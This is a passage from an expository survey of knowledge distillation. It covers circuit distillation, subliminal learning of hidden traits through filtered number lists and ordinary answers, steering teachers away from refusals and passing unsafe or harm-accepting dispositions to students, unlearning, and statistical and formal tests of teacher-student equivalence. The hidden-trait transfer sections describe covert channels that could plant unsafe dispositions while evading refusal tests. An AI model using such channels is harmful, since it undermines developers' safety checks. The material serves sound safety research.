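### Heads with equal effects and different jobs

The method depends on pairing the right heads, and the effect of removing a head is weak evidence of what it computes. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds four numbers, 3, 4, 5 and 2. One neuron computes 3 + 4 and another computes 5 + 2. Each contributes 7 to the total of 14, so removing either one has the same effect on the output. If the developer pairs the student's first neuron with the teacher's second, the CKA term will push the student to track the wrong two numbers.

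An interchange intervention would reveal the mistake. With 1, 1, 5 and 2 as the source input, swapping in the first neuron's value changes the total from 14 to 9, while swapping in the second neuron's leaves it at 14.

The formula that Wadhwa and colleagues print has a further problem, because it measures both models' losses from the student's accuracy. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the accuracies of the teacher and student, and $P_{-t}$ and $Q_{-s}$ their accuracies without teacher head $t$ and student head $s$. The distance between two heads is

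$$\big|(Q-Q_{-s})-(Q-P_{-t})\big| = \big|P_{-t}-Q_{-s}\big|$$

The student's accuracy cancels out, so the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate, even if the removals lower accuracy by different amounts. Suppose that the student scores 72% and the teacher 85%, and that removing one of the student's heads lowers its score to 70%. Removing a teacher head that also lowers accuracy by two points leaves the teacher at 83%, which is 13 points away. Removing one that lowers accuracy by 15 points leaves the teacher at 70%, a perfect match, so the rule pairs a minor head in the student with a major one in the teacher.

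If no single teacher head lowers the score by as much as 13 points when removed, every student head whose removal does any harm has the same closest match, the teacher's most important head. Circuit distillation may then beat random pairing partly because it uses more important teacher heads as targets, even if many of the pairs are wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues call the matching rule a heuristic and expect that better ones exist. *KDFP* (2026) leaves attention heads out of its distillation, on the grounds that heads specialise and a meaningful mapping between two models is hard to guarantee.

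### Conditions, and methods that relax them

Wadhwa and colleagues state three conditions for using circuit distillation. The developer needs access to the teacher's internals, someone must already have identified the teacher's circuit for the skill, and the student must have a weak form of that skill, because otherwise it has nothing to pair with the teacher's circuit. DistilGPT-2 would fail the last condition for the task of identifying indirect objects, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that some heads from the early steps of the circuit for that task still have a small effect in DistilGPT-2.

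The experiments also transferred only one narrow skill at a time. Broad abilities such as writing or general reasoning may involve most of the network, and Wadhwa and colleagues recommend standard distillation for making a generally capable small model. No one has tested whether a developer could transfer dozens of circuits into one student without the circuits disturbing one another.

Two methods from 2026 need neither a known circuit nor a pairing of heads. Shi and colleagues, who had found that closely matched states can disrupt a student, first build a hybrid by feeding the teacher's hidden states through small converters into a frozen copy of the student. They train only the converters until the hybrid's output resembles the teacher's, then train the student alone to reproduce the hybrid's hidden states on text the student generates.

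With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy on 40 competition problems from 14.5% to 39.1%. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 35.3%, and the teacher scored 66.1%. The advantage over ordinary distillation was larger with a teacher specialised in mathematics, at 40.2% against 33.1%. But the hybrid's later layers are the student's own, so the student learns states that are useful to its existing computation. That is a sensible way to raise accuracy, but it may lead the student away from the teacher's steps. Shi and colleagues found that training changed which solution methods the student preferred on two problems picked for the student's success, but they did not compare those preferences with the teacher's.

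*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) uses a program to find the important attention heads. The task is to assign diagnosis codes from a set of 5,651 to hospital discharge summaries. Eight of the teacher's 1,600 heads account for much of its choice of a code's first letter. Removing them reduces its preference for that letter by 62%, and copying their outputs into a run on another patient's summary restores 67% of the preference. Saha Roy then pools the attention of each model's 40 most important heads and trains the student to attend to the same passages as the teacher when the teacher chooses a code. Pooling removes the need to match individual heads.

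In SmolLM3-3B, a student from a different model family, the 40 most important heads restored 42% of the choice between two similar codes before training. They restored 48% after standard distillation at the same numerical precision and 77% with the attention term, compared with 85% in the teacher. When Saha Roy applied the attention term at random positions instead, they restored 30%.

These percentages measure how much of the student's decision a few of its own heads carry. A higher share makes the decision easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that those heads work as the teacher's do, and Saha Roy explicitly does not claim to have copied the teacher's algorithm. The method did not detectably improve accuracy on the task. In a further test of 33 cases where a change to the evidence should change the code, its students responded no better than those from standard distillation. In a pilot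 on programming problems, the method did worse than standard distillation even at concentrating decisions in a few heads.

Both methods still need access to the teacher's hidden states or attention, so a customer who receives only a model's text, or even its full probabilities, can't use either.

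## Which traits of character pass from teacher to student

Even a student trained only on a teacher's text may pick up traits of the teacher that don't seem to be in the text. Besides skills, a language model has dispositions, such as a preference for certain recommendations or a habit of running tests before editing a program. These dispositions show when several responses would all be competent, so accuracy tests mostly miss them.

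The student may lose a trait that its developer wanted to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests. It may also acquire an unwanted trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. A lost trait is easier to catch because the developer knows what to test for. An unwanted trait can make the student a more faithful copy if the teacher has it too, but it is still a failure if the developer chose the training data to keep that trait out.

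### A preference carried by lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the best-known case of an unwanted trait passing from teacher to student. They gave a language model a system prompt (instructions that apply to the whole conversation) telling it to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. The student came to prefer owls, although its training lists contained only numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and also found it when they trained students on computer code or written reasoning.

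Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats, and collected 2,000 answers from each model about its favourite animal. The original model chose cats 3.1% of the time. A control student, trained on number lists from a teacher without the cat prompt, chose them 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't create the preference by itself. The student trained on lists from the teacher with the cat prompt chose cats 91.1% of the time.

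The kind of training text made a large difference. In a further test, students chose cats 90.8% of the time after training on number lists, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after the same teacher's answers to medical questions. The test covered only one animal and one model, but it suggests that a developer can't judge the risk by how meaningful the data look.

The teacher prefers cats only while the prompt instructs it to, but the student acquires the preference as a lasting trait and shows it without any prompt.

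### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect, which Zhang and Chen (2026) restate simply in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. The teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The student then takes one training step towards matching some of the teacher's outputs, which need not be related to what the teacher learned.

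Let $J$ be the table of slopes that gives how fast each of those outputs changes with each weight. (The earlier Jacobian gave slopes with respect to the input.) For a small $\Delta$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with step size $\eta$, its weights change by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

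The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Because $\|J\Delta\|^2$ can't be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever inputs it trains on. Suppose the teacher's change was one step of gradient descent of size $\epsilon$ on some loss $L$, so that $\Delta = -\epsilon\nabla L$. The student's value of $L$ then changes by about $-(\eta/\epsilon)\|J\Delta\|^2$, so the student gets better at whatever the teacher was learning or stays the same.

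A model with two weights can illustrate how traits pass from teacher to student. Its number output is $w_1$, and its liking for cats is $w_1 + w_2$. The teacher starts with weights (0, 0), and one training step to increase its liking for cats raises both weights to 0.1. Students then train only to match the teacher's number output.

| | Weights | Number output | Liking for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
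| Teacher after its step | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Student with the same start, before | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Student with the same start, after | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Student with another start, before | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Student with another start, after | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The student with the same starting point as the teacher acquires half of the teacher's preference for cats. The other student matches the teacher's number outputs equally well, but its preference for cats falls below its original level.

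The theorem has strong assumptions. Both models must start from the same weights, and both steps must be small enough for the slopes to stay roughly constant. The teacher's change must also affect the outputs that the student matches, because if $J\Delta$ is zero the student learns nothing. The theorem covers only the student's first step, while real training takes thousands.

### Learning digits from noise

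Cloud and colleagues devised a small experiment with handwritten digits to check what happens after the first step. The network has the usual ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits. This training doesn't target the extra outputs, but it changes them because they depend on the same earlier layers. The student then sees only images of random noise and learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs.

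In Kitkana and Arora (2026), *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, students with three extra outputs classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing, although they had trained on no digits or labels. With a slightly different network, Li and colleagues got 75.2% when student and teacher started from the same random weights and 9.5% when they didn't. The student's learning took place in the shared layers, since training those layers alone gave 73.1%, while training only the final layer left the student at chance.

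Kitkana and Arora measured whether each of the student's training steps also reduced its errors on digits. Most did (78%), but only slightly. The average cosine similarity between a step and the best direction for learning digits was 0.0075, where 0 means no relation. When they removed this small component from every step, the student still matched the extra outputs as closely as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This is good evidence that many small movements toward the teacher cause the transfer. A proposed defence, which holds the student near its starting point early in training, only reduced accuracy to 49.0%.

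The transfer also has limits. Zhang and Chen mainly study simulated quantum networks but ran ordinary ones for comparison. As they moved the teacher further from the shared start, the student at first did better, because the teacher had learned more, but beyond some distance it did worse. By then the slopes had changed so much that matching the teacher's outputs no longer led the student towards the teacher's weights.

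In another of their experiments, sharing the teacher's starting weights wasn't enough for students to pick up its behavior. They trained a network on digits and clothing, then trained a teacher from it to confuse trousers with sandals. Students with the same starting weights learned only the teacher's digit outputs, on images of digits. Those outputs barely reflected the change in how the teacher classified clothing. A very narrow network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, wider ones picked up less, and two small convolutional networks picked up almost none.

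### Why the same start did not help image classifiers

Stanton and colleagues found that giving a student its teacher's initial random weights did not change how closely the two agreed. This seems to contradict a theorem that requires the two to start from the same weights, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Image classifiers | Digit networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | Random weights | Random weights | A fully trained model |
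| How the teacher departs from it | Full training on photographs | A few passes through the digits | A prompt or some fine-tuning |
| What the student matches | Probabilities of all classes | Outputs with no assigned meaning | Text unrelated to the trait |
| What researchers measure | Agreement with the teacher | Accuracy on digits | One particular trait |

The distance between the student's starting weights and the teacher's final weights is probably the most important factor. By the end of training, an image classifier has moved far from its random initial weights, and the theorem's approximation no longer holds. A language-model student starts from a model that has nearly all of the teacher's abilities and differs from the teacher only slightly. This is closer to the mixing experiment, where students matched the teacher almost perfectly if they started near enough to its final weights.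 The length of training has a similar effect. Stanton and colleagues trained students for hundreds of epochs, compared with about five in the digit experiments, so their students had far more time to drift.

The comparison groups also differed. In the digit experiment, a student without the shared start learned nothing useful, because noise and meaningless outputs can teach digits only to a student that has it. Both groups of image students learned from the teacher's probabilities on real photographs, so both did fairly well, and a shared start could only have added to what they learned that way.

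Overall agreement can also miss a change in a single trait. If questions about favourite animals make up one in a thousand test prompts, a student could switch entirely to cats without changing its overall agreement by more than 0.1 percentage points. The two results are therefore compatible, though this explanation combines experiments on very different networks. If it is correct, the benefit of a shared starting point should fade as the teacher trains for longer. Researchers could test this by distilling from a single image classifier at several stages of its training.

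### How a prompt becomes a trait

The theorem assumes that training has changed the teacher's weights, but a system prompt leaves them unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fill this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They recorded a model's activations with and without a prompt such as "You love cats" and took the average difference. This difference is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

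An unprompted teacher with the vector added to its activations produced number lists that passed on the preference. When the teacher was prompted but the vector's direction was removed from its activations, the lists passed on almost nothing. The students' activations had moved in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the new behaviour. Adding a fixed vector has much the same effect as a small change to a layer's weights, which may be why the theorem is a reasonable guide here.

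The vector also helps to predict which traits pass from teacher to student. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that students tended to acquire a preference when the vector could produce it directly. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect and the preference didn't transfer.

It also explains why number lists usually work only between copies of the same model. A vector for "cats" changes what a model writes about animals in ways that other models could recognise. It also changes which numbers the model chooses, but in a way that depends on how that particular model stores its concepts. Blank and colleagues found that adding OLMo's own steering vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting number lists from a similarly prompted Qwen, whereas in the same test within a single model, the vectors usually improved predictions.

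The effect also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, but not when they trained all the weights. It also disappeared when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent. Some weights then received updates large enough to swamp the faint signal.

### Measuring how much passes

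A preference for cats is harmless, but the same method can weaken a model's safety. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, a study from June, steered teachers away from refusing harmful requests. The teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students built from the same model trained on the answers. GPT-4.1 judged how each model responded to 100 harmful requests. If $t$ and $s$ are the shares of unsafe responses from the steered teacher and its student, and $t_0$ and $s_0$ are the shares from the unsteered teacher and its student, the transfer ratio is

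$$\tau = \frac{s - s_0}{t - t_0}$$

| Steering strength | Llama 2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama 2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | | |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

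Llama 2's students stayed almost as safe as the control until steering had removed nearly all of the teacher's refusals. Qwen2.5's students became less safe with much milder steering of their teacher. König and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's safety training resists the signal more strongly, but they did not test this.

"Subliminal" may be too strong a word for this result. The answers were in ordinary language, and a teacher that no longer refuses anything might also drop its warnings or sound more eager to please, which a student could learn from the visible text. König and colleagues discarded garbled answers but don't describe filtering for tone. They also did not compare their steering with steering by a random vector of the same size.

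A small trial can also miss traits that a larger dataset would pass on. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on filtered lists of numbers from teachers that preferred one of 16 animals or 16 plants. They varied how many lists they used for training and compared each student with a control whose teacher had no such preference. They counted a trait as standing out if it rose more than every alternative on a fixed list.

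With 1,000 lists, only 2 of the 16 animals stood out, and a student whose teacher loved tigers might, for instance, come to prefer lions. With 40,000 lists, 14 stood out. For plants, the count rose from 2 to 11 as the lists increased from 10,000 to 100,000. Repeating the same lists helped less than adding new ones, as one would expect if each list contained a faint signal and a lot of noise.

Dong and colleagues also prompted a teacher to be evil and trained students on its number lists. On 300 open questions, such as what the student would do as ruler of the world, a majority of five human judges marked 3.3% of the control's answers unsafe. The share rose to 11.7% with 10,000 lists, 25.3% with 20,000 and 38.0% with 40,000. An automated jury gave similar figures, rising from 2.0% to 33.7%. Yet the student was about as likely as before to open its replies to harmful requests with a refusal,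 so a standard refusal test could have missed the change. Students also became better at mathematics when they trained on number lists from a teacher with extra training in school mathematics.

Some traits passed between unrelated models. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was another model, such as Claude or GPT, and trained a Gemma student on the teacher's number lists after removing all the names. Each of the five identities they tried eventually became the student's top choice, though some required 100,000 lists. Animal and plant preferences also passed between model families, but more weakly and less reliably. Blank and colleagues typically trained on 10,000 lists, so the apparent need for related models may partly reflect too little training data.

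### Ordinary answers and unrelated students

In *Imprinting* (October 2026), Tang and Yen tested a student trained on a larger teacher's correct answers to ordinary questions, with the two models coming from different families. Developers are more likely to use this setup than to train a student on random numbers, which few do.

Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, making one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other less willing. Both scored about the same as the original on knowledge tests. The original and the two versions then answered science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly. They trained three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the answers. The test for this trait, ManagerBench, puts a model in charge of an operation and has it choose between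 its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people.

The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option in 56.3% of these scenarios and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%, a gap of 31.4 points. Their students were trained only on correct answers to questions unrelated to safety. Qwen2.5-7B students of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option 58.7% of the time and those of the harm-accepting teacher 31.0%, reproducing about 88% of the gap. Students built on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B reproduced about 75%.

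The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and the Granite students of those teachers hardly differed. The effect was also narrower than a general change in safety. Students of the harm-accepting teacher were not consistently more willing to help with harmful requests, and students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more reluctant to act when only property was at risk.

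Tang and Yen looked for the signal by comparing the two teachers word by word. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the teachers would have continued the same text with different tokens, often ordinary words such as "rather" or "hold". They then trained new students without learning from those positions:

| Positions left out of training | Gap between Qwen2.5-7B students | Gap between Granite students |
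|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| The same number, at random | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Those where the teachers differ | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

These few positions carry much, but not all, of the signal. The gap also remained after another model paraphrased the answers. With on-policy distillation, which uses no text from the teacher, students of the harm-accepting teacher were still 7 to 9 points less careful.

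The theorem can't explain these results, because the models have different weights and the students are much smaller than their teachers. The simplest explanation is that a disposition affects how a model words ordinary answers in ways that other models can learn from, even if people don't notice them. Number lists contain little that models from different families interpret alike, so they pass on the trait much more easily between closely related models. Tang and Yen's experiment is therefore the more relevant warning for anyone replacing a large teacher with a smaller student. However, its teachers had been trained to differ sharply, and two ordinary teachers might differ less.

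### Whether later safety training removes the shift

Developers usually train a model further after distillation, which might remove an unwanted disposition. Tang and Yen tried preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to favour the better one, using a general collection of safety examples. The figures are the share of scenarios in which the student avoided harm:

| Student | Teacher | Before | After |
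|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

All four students became more careful, but the teacher's influence remained. The gap between the Qwen2.5-7B students shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8 points, and the gap between the Granite students shrank from 16.6 to 7.0. Training on examples written to resemble the test didn't close the gap either.

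Whether a remaining trace of the teacher matters depends on the developer's aim. After the extra training, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher was more careful than the original teacher's student had been before it, so its behaviour had arguably been repaired even though a trace remained. But it had also become more reluctant to act in scenarios where only property was at risk. After ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples, without the paired comparisons, all four students avoided harm in less than 8% of scenarios and helped with many more harmful requests.

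### A coding agent's way of working

A student can also inherit how its teacher goes about a task. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compares 284 runs by a teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 498 runs by its student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model trained on records of Claude's work. Both agents fix bugs in real software by searching files, editing them and running tests.

The student used every type of action that the teacher used, but this is weak evidence of inheritance because both worked within the same software, with a fixed set of tools. How often they used each type is more informative. Oderinwale compared agents' mixes of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence that is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Teacher and student were 0.25 apart, while models from the same family but different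 generations were 0.52 apart. Teacher and student also shared their most distinctive habit, running a test straight after creating a file. There is no comparison with the Qwen model before it learned from Claude.

The student's actions were less varied than the teacher's. Their entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, was 0.41 bits lower, equivalent to choosing evenly among about a quarter fewer actions. If the teacher tries an unusual approach when the usual one fails, such a student may do so less often.

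Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher more closely could help the student succeed. The student's runs shared 0.204 of the teacher's patterns of tool use when it fixed the bug and 0.193 when it failed. This difference is too small to be strong evidence, especially without a margin of error. Easier bugs may also have one obvious solution, which would lead any two competent agents to work more alike. Both figures are low, so the student seems to have inherited the teacher's general habits without taking the same steps on a particular bug.

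### Abilities hidden beneath the outputs

Developers sometimes want a student not to inherit one of its teacher's abilities. They may train a model to stop using dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning, but the knowledge often remains in the weights, and a little further training can bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained students from random weights on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The students learned the model's visible behaviour but not its hidden ability.

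A student that starts from random weights can learn only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer showed the ability. It also lacks the shared starting weights that the theorem requires. The student therefore does not faithfully copy the teacher's internal computation, which in this case makes it safer than the teacher.

The protection depends on the student's starting weights. Lee and colleagues also tried starting from the teacher's weights with random noise added. With less noise, the student has less to relearn and so needs less computation, but more of the hidden ability can be recovered. A quantised copy has no protection, because it keeps the teacher's weights with only small rounding errors, and a lightly pruned copy may have little.

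## How a claim of faithfulness can be tested

A refusal test alone could have missed how the "evil" teacher's number lists had changed its student. To interpret a test, we need to know which inputs it covers, in what respect it compares the two models, and how much difference it allows. A claim of faithfulness has the same three parts:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,d(p(x),\,q(x)) > m\,\big] \le r$$

$D$ is the source of the inputs, and $d$ measures how much the student differs from the teacher in the chosen respect. The margin consists of two numbers, $m$ and $r$. A difference of up to $m$ doesn't matter, and a larger difference may occur on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs.

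The claim "the student behaves like the teacher" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which requests it covers or how often the answers may differ. A testable version is "on requests like last month's, the student gives a different answer from the teacher at most once in 1,000."

### A random sample of requests

Suppose an operator draws 3,000 requests at random from those its users send, runs both models on them and finds no disagreements. If the models disagree on a share $r$ of all requests, the chance of no disagreements in $n$ independent draws is $(1-r)^n$. This chance is below 5% when

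$$n\ln(1-r) < \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$, so the condition becomes $r > 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 requests, $3/n$ is 0.1%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than 0.1% of requests.

If people use the student a million times a day, that limit still allows up to 1,000 disagreements a day. To lower it to one a day, the operator would need to see 3 million requests without a disagreement. When a sample does contain disagreements, the same reasoning gives a range for the disagreement rate. The two caregiver-matching models disagreed on 77 of 880 cases, which puts the rate between about 7% and 11%.

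A random sample also gives little information about rare requests. If one request in 1,000 concerns drug doses, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them. An operator who cares about doses should sample those requests separately. Finding no disagreements in 300 of them would put the disagreement rate for that topic below 1%.

The bound holds only if future requests come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a Spanish tax question, and on half of these the student is wrong and the teacher is right. A sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing no Spanish tax questions. If the company then opens an office in Madrid and these questions grow to 5% of requests, they alone will make the models disagree on 2.5% of requests, which is 25 times the bound.

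If no kind of request becomes more than $w$ times as common as it was when the operator took the sample, the rate of disagreement can grow by at most a factor of $w$. This limit doesn't apply to new kinds of request, or to people who look for inputs that make the student fail. The sampled requests must also be independent. A sample of 3,000 requests from 30 customers who keep asking the same things provides much less evidence than the formula assumes.

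### Finding no difference

Researchers often report that a student's accuracy was "not significantly different" from its teacher's, but this can mean only that the test was too small to detect a difference. Suppose that, on a test of 200 questions, the student gets 13 wrong that the teacher got right, and 13 right that the teacher got wrong. The measured difference in accuracy is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 5.

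An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin, and requires evidence against it. The tester chooses the margin in advance, say 2 points, and declares the models equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin. The student fails this test on 200 questions. If the same pattern held over 5,000 questions, with 325 answers lost and 325 gained, the interval would be 1 point either way and the student would pass.

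Checking 3,000 requests and finding no disagreement is also an equivalence test, with a margin of 0.1%. But an equivalence test shows equivalence only on the measure tested, and the student that passed on accuracy still had a flip rate of 13%.

### Comparing distributions of text

Counting disagreements is awkward when models sample their responses, because even an exact copy of the teacher will often respond differently by chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two models' distributions of responses instead. They consider companies that sell access to open models such as Llama and may have quantised or otherwise altered them without telling customers. A customer collects responses to the same prompts from the company's service and from a copy of the model that uses the published weights, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

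The test measures whether responses from the same source resemble each other more than responses from different sources do. Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two responses have the same token. For each prompt, the distance between reference $P$ and service $Q$, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

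If each suggestion in the earlier dinner example is treated as one token, two of the teacher's responses match 38% of the time, two of the soup-only student's always match, and a teacher response matches a student response 50% of the time. The distance between this student and the teacher is 0.38 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.38. For an exact copy of the teacher, it is 0.38 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.38 = 0. This measure therefore favours the exact copy, whereas matching single responses favoured the soup-only student.

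The customer repeatedly draws two sets of responses from the reference copy and measures the distance between them to find out how large a distance can arise by chance. If the distance between the service's responses and the reference copy's is larger than 95% of these distances, the customer concludes that the distributions differ.

The test compares tokens position by position, so it can miss differences in how words combine. Suppose one model answers "take aspirin" or "avoid alcohol", each half the time, and another answers "take alcohol" or "avoid aspirin", also each half the time. Both models use each word equally often in each position, so the distance between them is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that different distributions can have a distance of zero, but they chose this measure because it needs few samples.

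The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and about 10 responses to each. It detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text) with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When they compared text character by character, as customers of many services must, the test always detected a swap between models from different families, but it detected a swap between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

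In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They flagged 11 as matching neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, a co-author, co-founded one of the companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no company knew of the research before publication. The results are now two years old. A flagged service also isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, distance from Meta's version explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

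The test suits a service that claims to run an exact model. A distilled student's distribution is rarely identical to its teacher's, so the student would almost certainly fail with enough samples. If it passes with few samples, that may only mean the test was too weak. For a student, the estimated distance between the two distributions is more useful than the pass-or-fail result, provided the buyer has decided how much distance is acceptable.

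*DiFR* (2025) describes two later approaches. In the first, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, the customer draws one response per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local reference copy. The customer then ranks the service's response among the others by the probability the reference copy assigns to its tokens. If the service and the reference copy run the same model, all ranks should be equally common. The second approach fixes the random numbers that both use for sampling. The same model should then write nearly the same text each time, which makes it much harder for a different model to pass.

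### Searching near known inputs

Random samples rarely contain the inputs on which two models differ most. Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, search for such inputs around test images. They call an image an adversarial disagreement example if the teacher and student agree on it but disagree on some slightly altered version. They also look for differences in confidence. A student is an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-faithful imitator of its teacher around an image $x$ if

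$$\max_j \big|p_j(x') - q_j(x')\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x$$

"Within $\epsilon$" means that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

The smallest $\delta$ that satisfies this is usually too hard to compute, so Lamb and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper limit for it. For the lower limit, an attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction increases the difference between the models. Any difference it finds is real, but it may miss a larger one. For the upper limit, a program bounds each neuron's response with straight lines, then calculates how far apart the models' outputs could be within those bounds. The true difference can't exceed this limit, though it may be much smaller.

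They also propose a training method, faithful distillation. For each training image, it looks for the slightly altered version on which the two models differ most, and trains the student to match the teacher on that version. These are the results for handwritten digits, with students about 38% smaller than their teacher. An image counts towards agreement only if the models agreed on it and an attack found no slightly altered version on which they disagreed.

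| Radius $\epsilon$ | Distillation | Agreement under attack | Largest difference found (average) | Proven limit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Standard | 96.3% | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| 0.025 | Faithful | 97.3% | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | Standard | 90.2% | 0.106 | 0.731 |
| 0.1 | Faithful | 95.6% | 0.061 | 0.248 |
| 0.2 | Standard | 68.7% | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | Faithful | 91.1% | 0.118 | 0.884 |

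At the smallest radius, the two limits are close together and the students look similar. At a radius of 0.2, the standard student disagrees with its teacher near many more images, which a test on the original images would not have shown. The proven limits are almost useless at that radius, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

The photographs in CIFAR-10 were harder. With changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, agreement under attack was 60% for the standard student and 80% for the faithful one. For one photograph, the attack found a difference of 0.433 between the standard student and the teacher, while the proven limit for the faithful student was 0.375, so the faithful student's worst-case difference from the teacher is certainly smaller for that photograph.

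Attacks alone can't establish which of two students is closer to the teacher. On some pictures of clothing, the apparent answer changed with the number of attack steps. The method also covers only small changes to known images, so a student that recognises cows by their background could still pass.

### Proving agreement over a region

The proven limits above are a simple form of formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a region without trying each one. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study what can be proved this way about a network and its pruned copy, for example that no output differs by more than a set amount, or that the top answer is always the same.

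Suppose a neuron in the original network computes $2x$ and the matching neuron in the copy computes $1.9x$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. A program that bounds each neuron separately gets ranges of ±2 and ±1.9, which would allow a difference of up to 3.9. A program that tracks the difference directly gets $0.1x$, which stays within ±0.1. The tool VeryDiff tracks such differences through both networks layer by layer. If the final bound is too loose, it splits the input region in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

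This works best when the networks have similar weights, as a network and its pruned copy do. It also requires both networks to have the same number of layers, which rules out many distilled students. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes reusing parts of a proof about the original network to check its compressed copy. Reuse worked better for quantised copies than for pruned ones, probably because quantisation mostly preserves which neurons are active.

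It is usually impossible to prove that the top answer never changes over a large region, because compression usually reverses some of the original network's closest decisions. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same answer only where the original network's confidence is at least some level $c$. If answer $i$ has a probability of at least $c$, its logit must exceed every other logit $z_j$ by a minimum amount:

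$$z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

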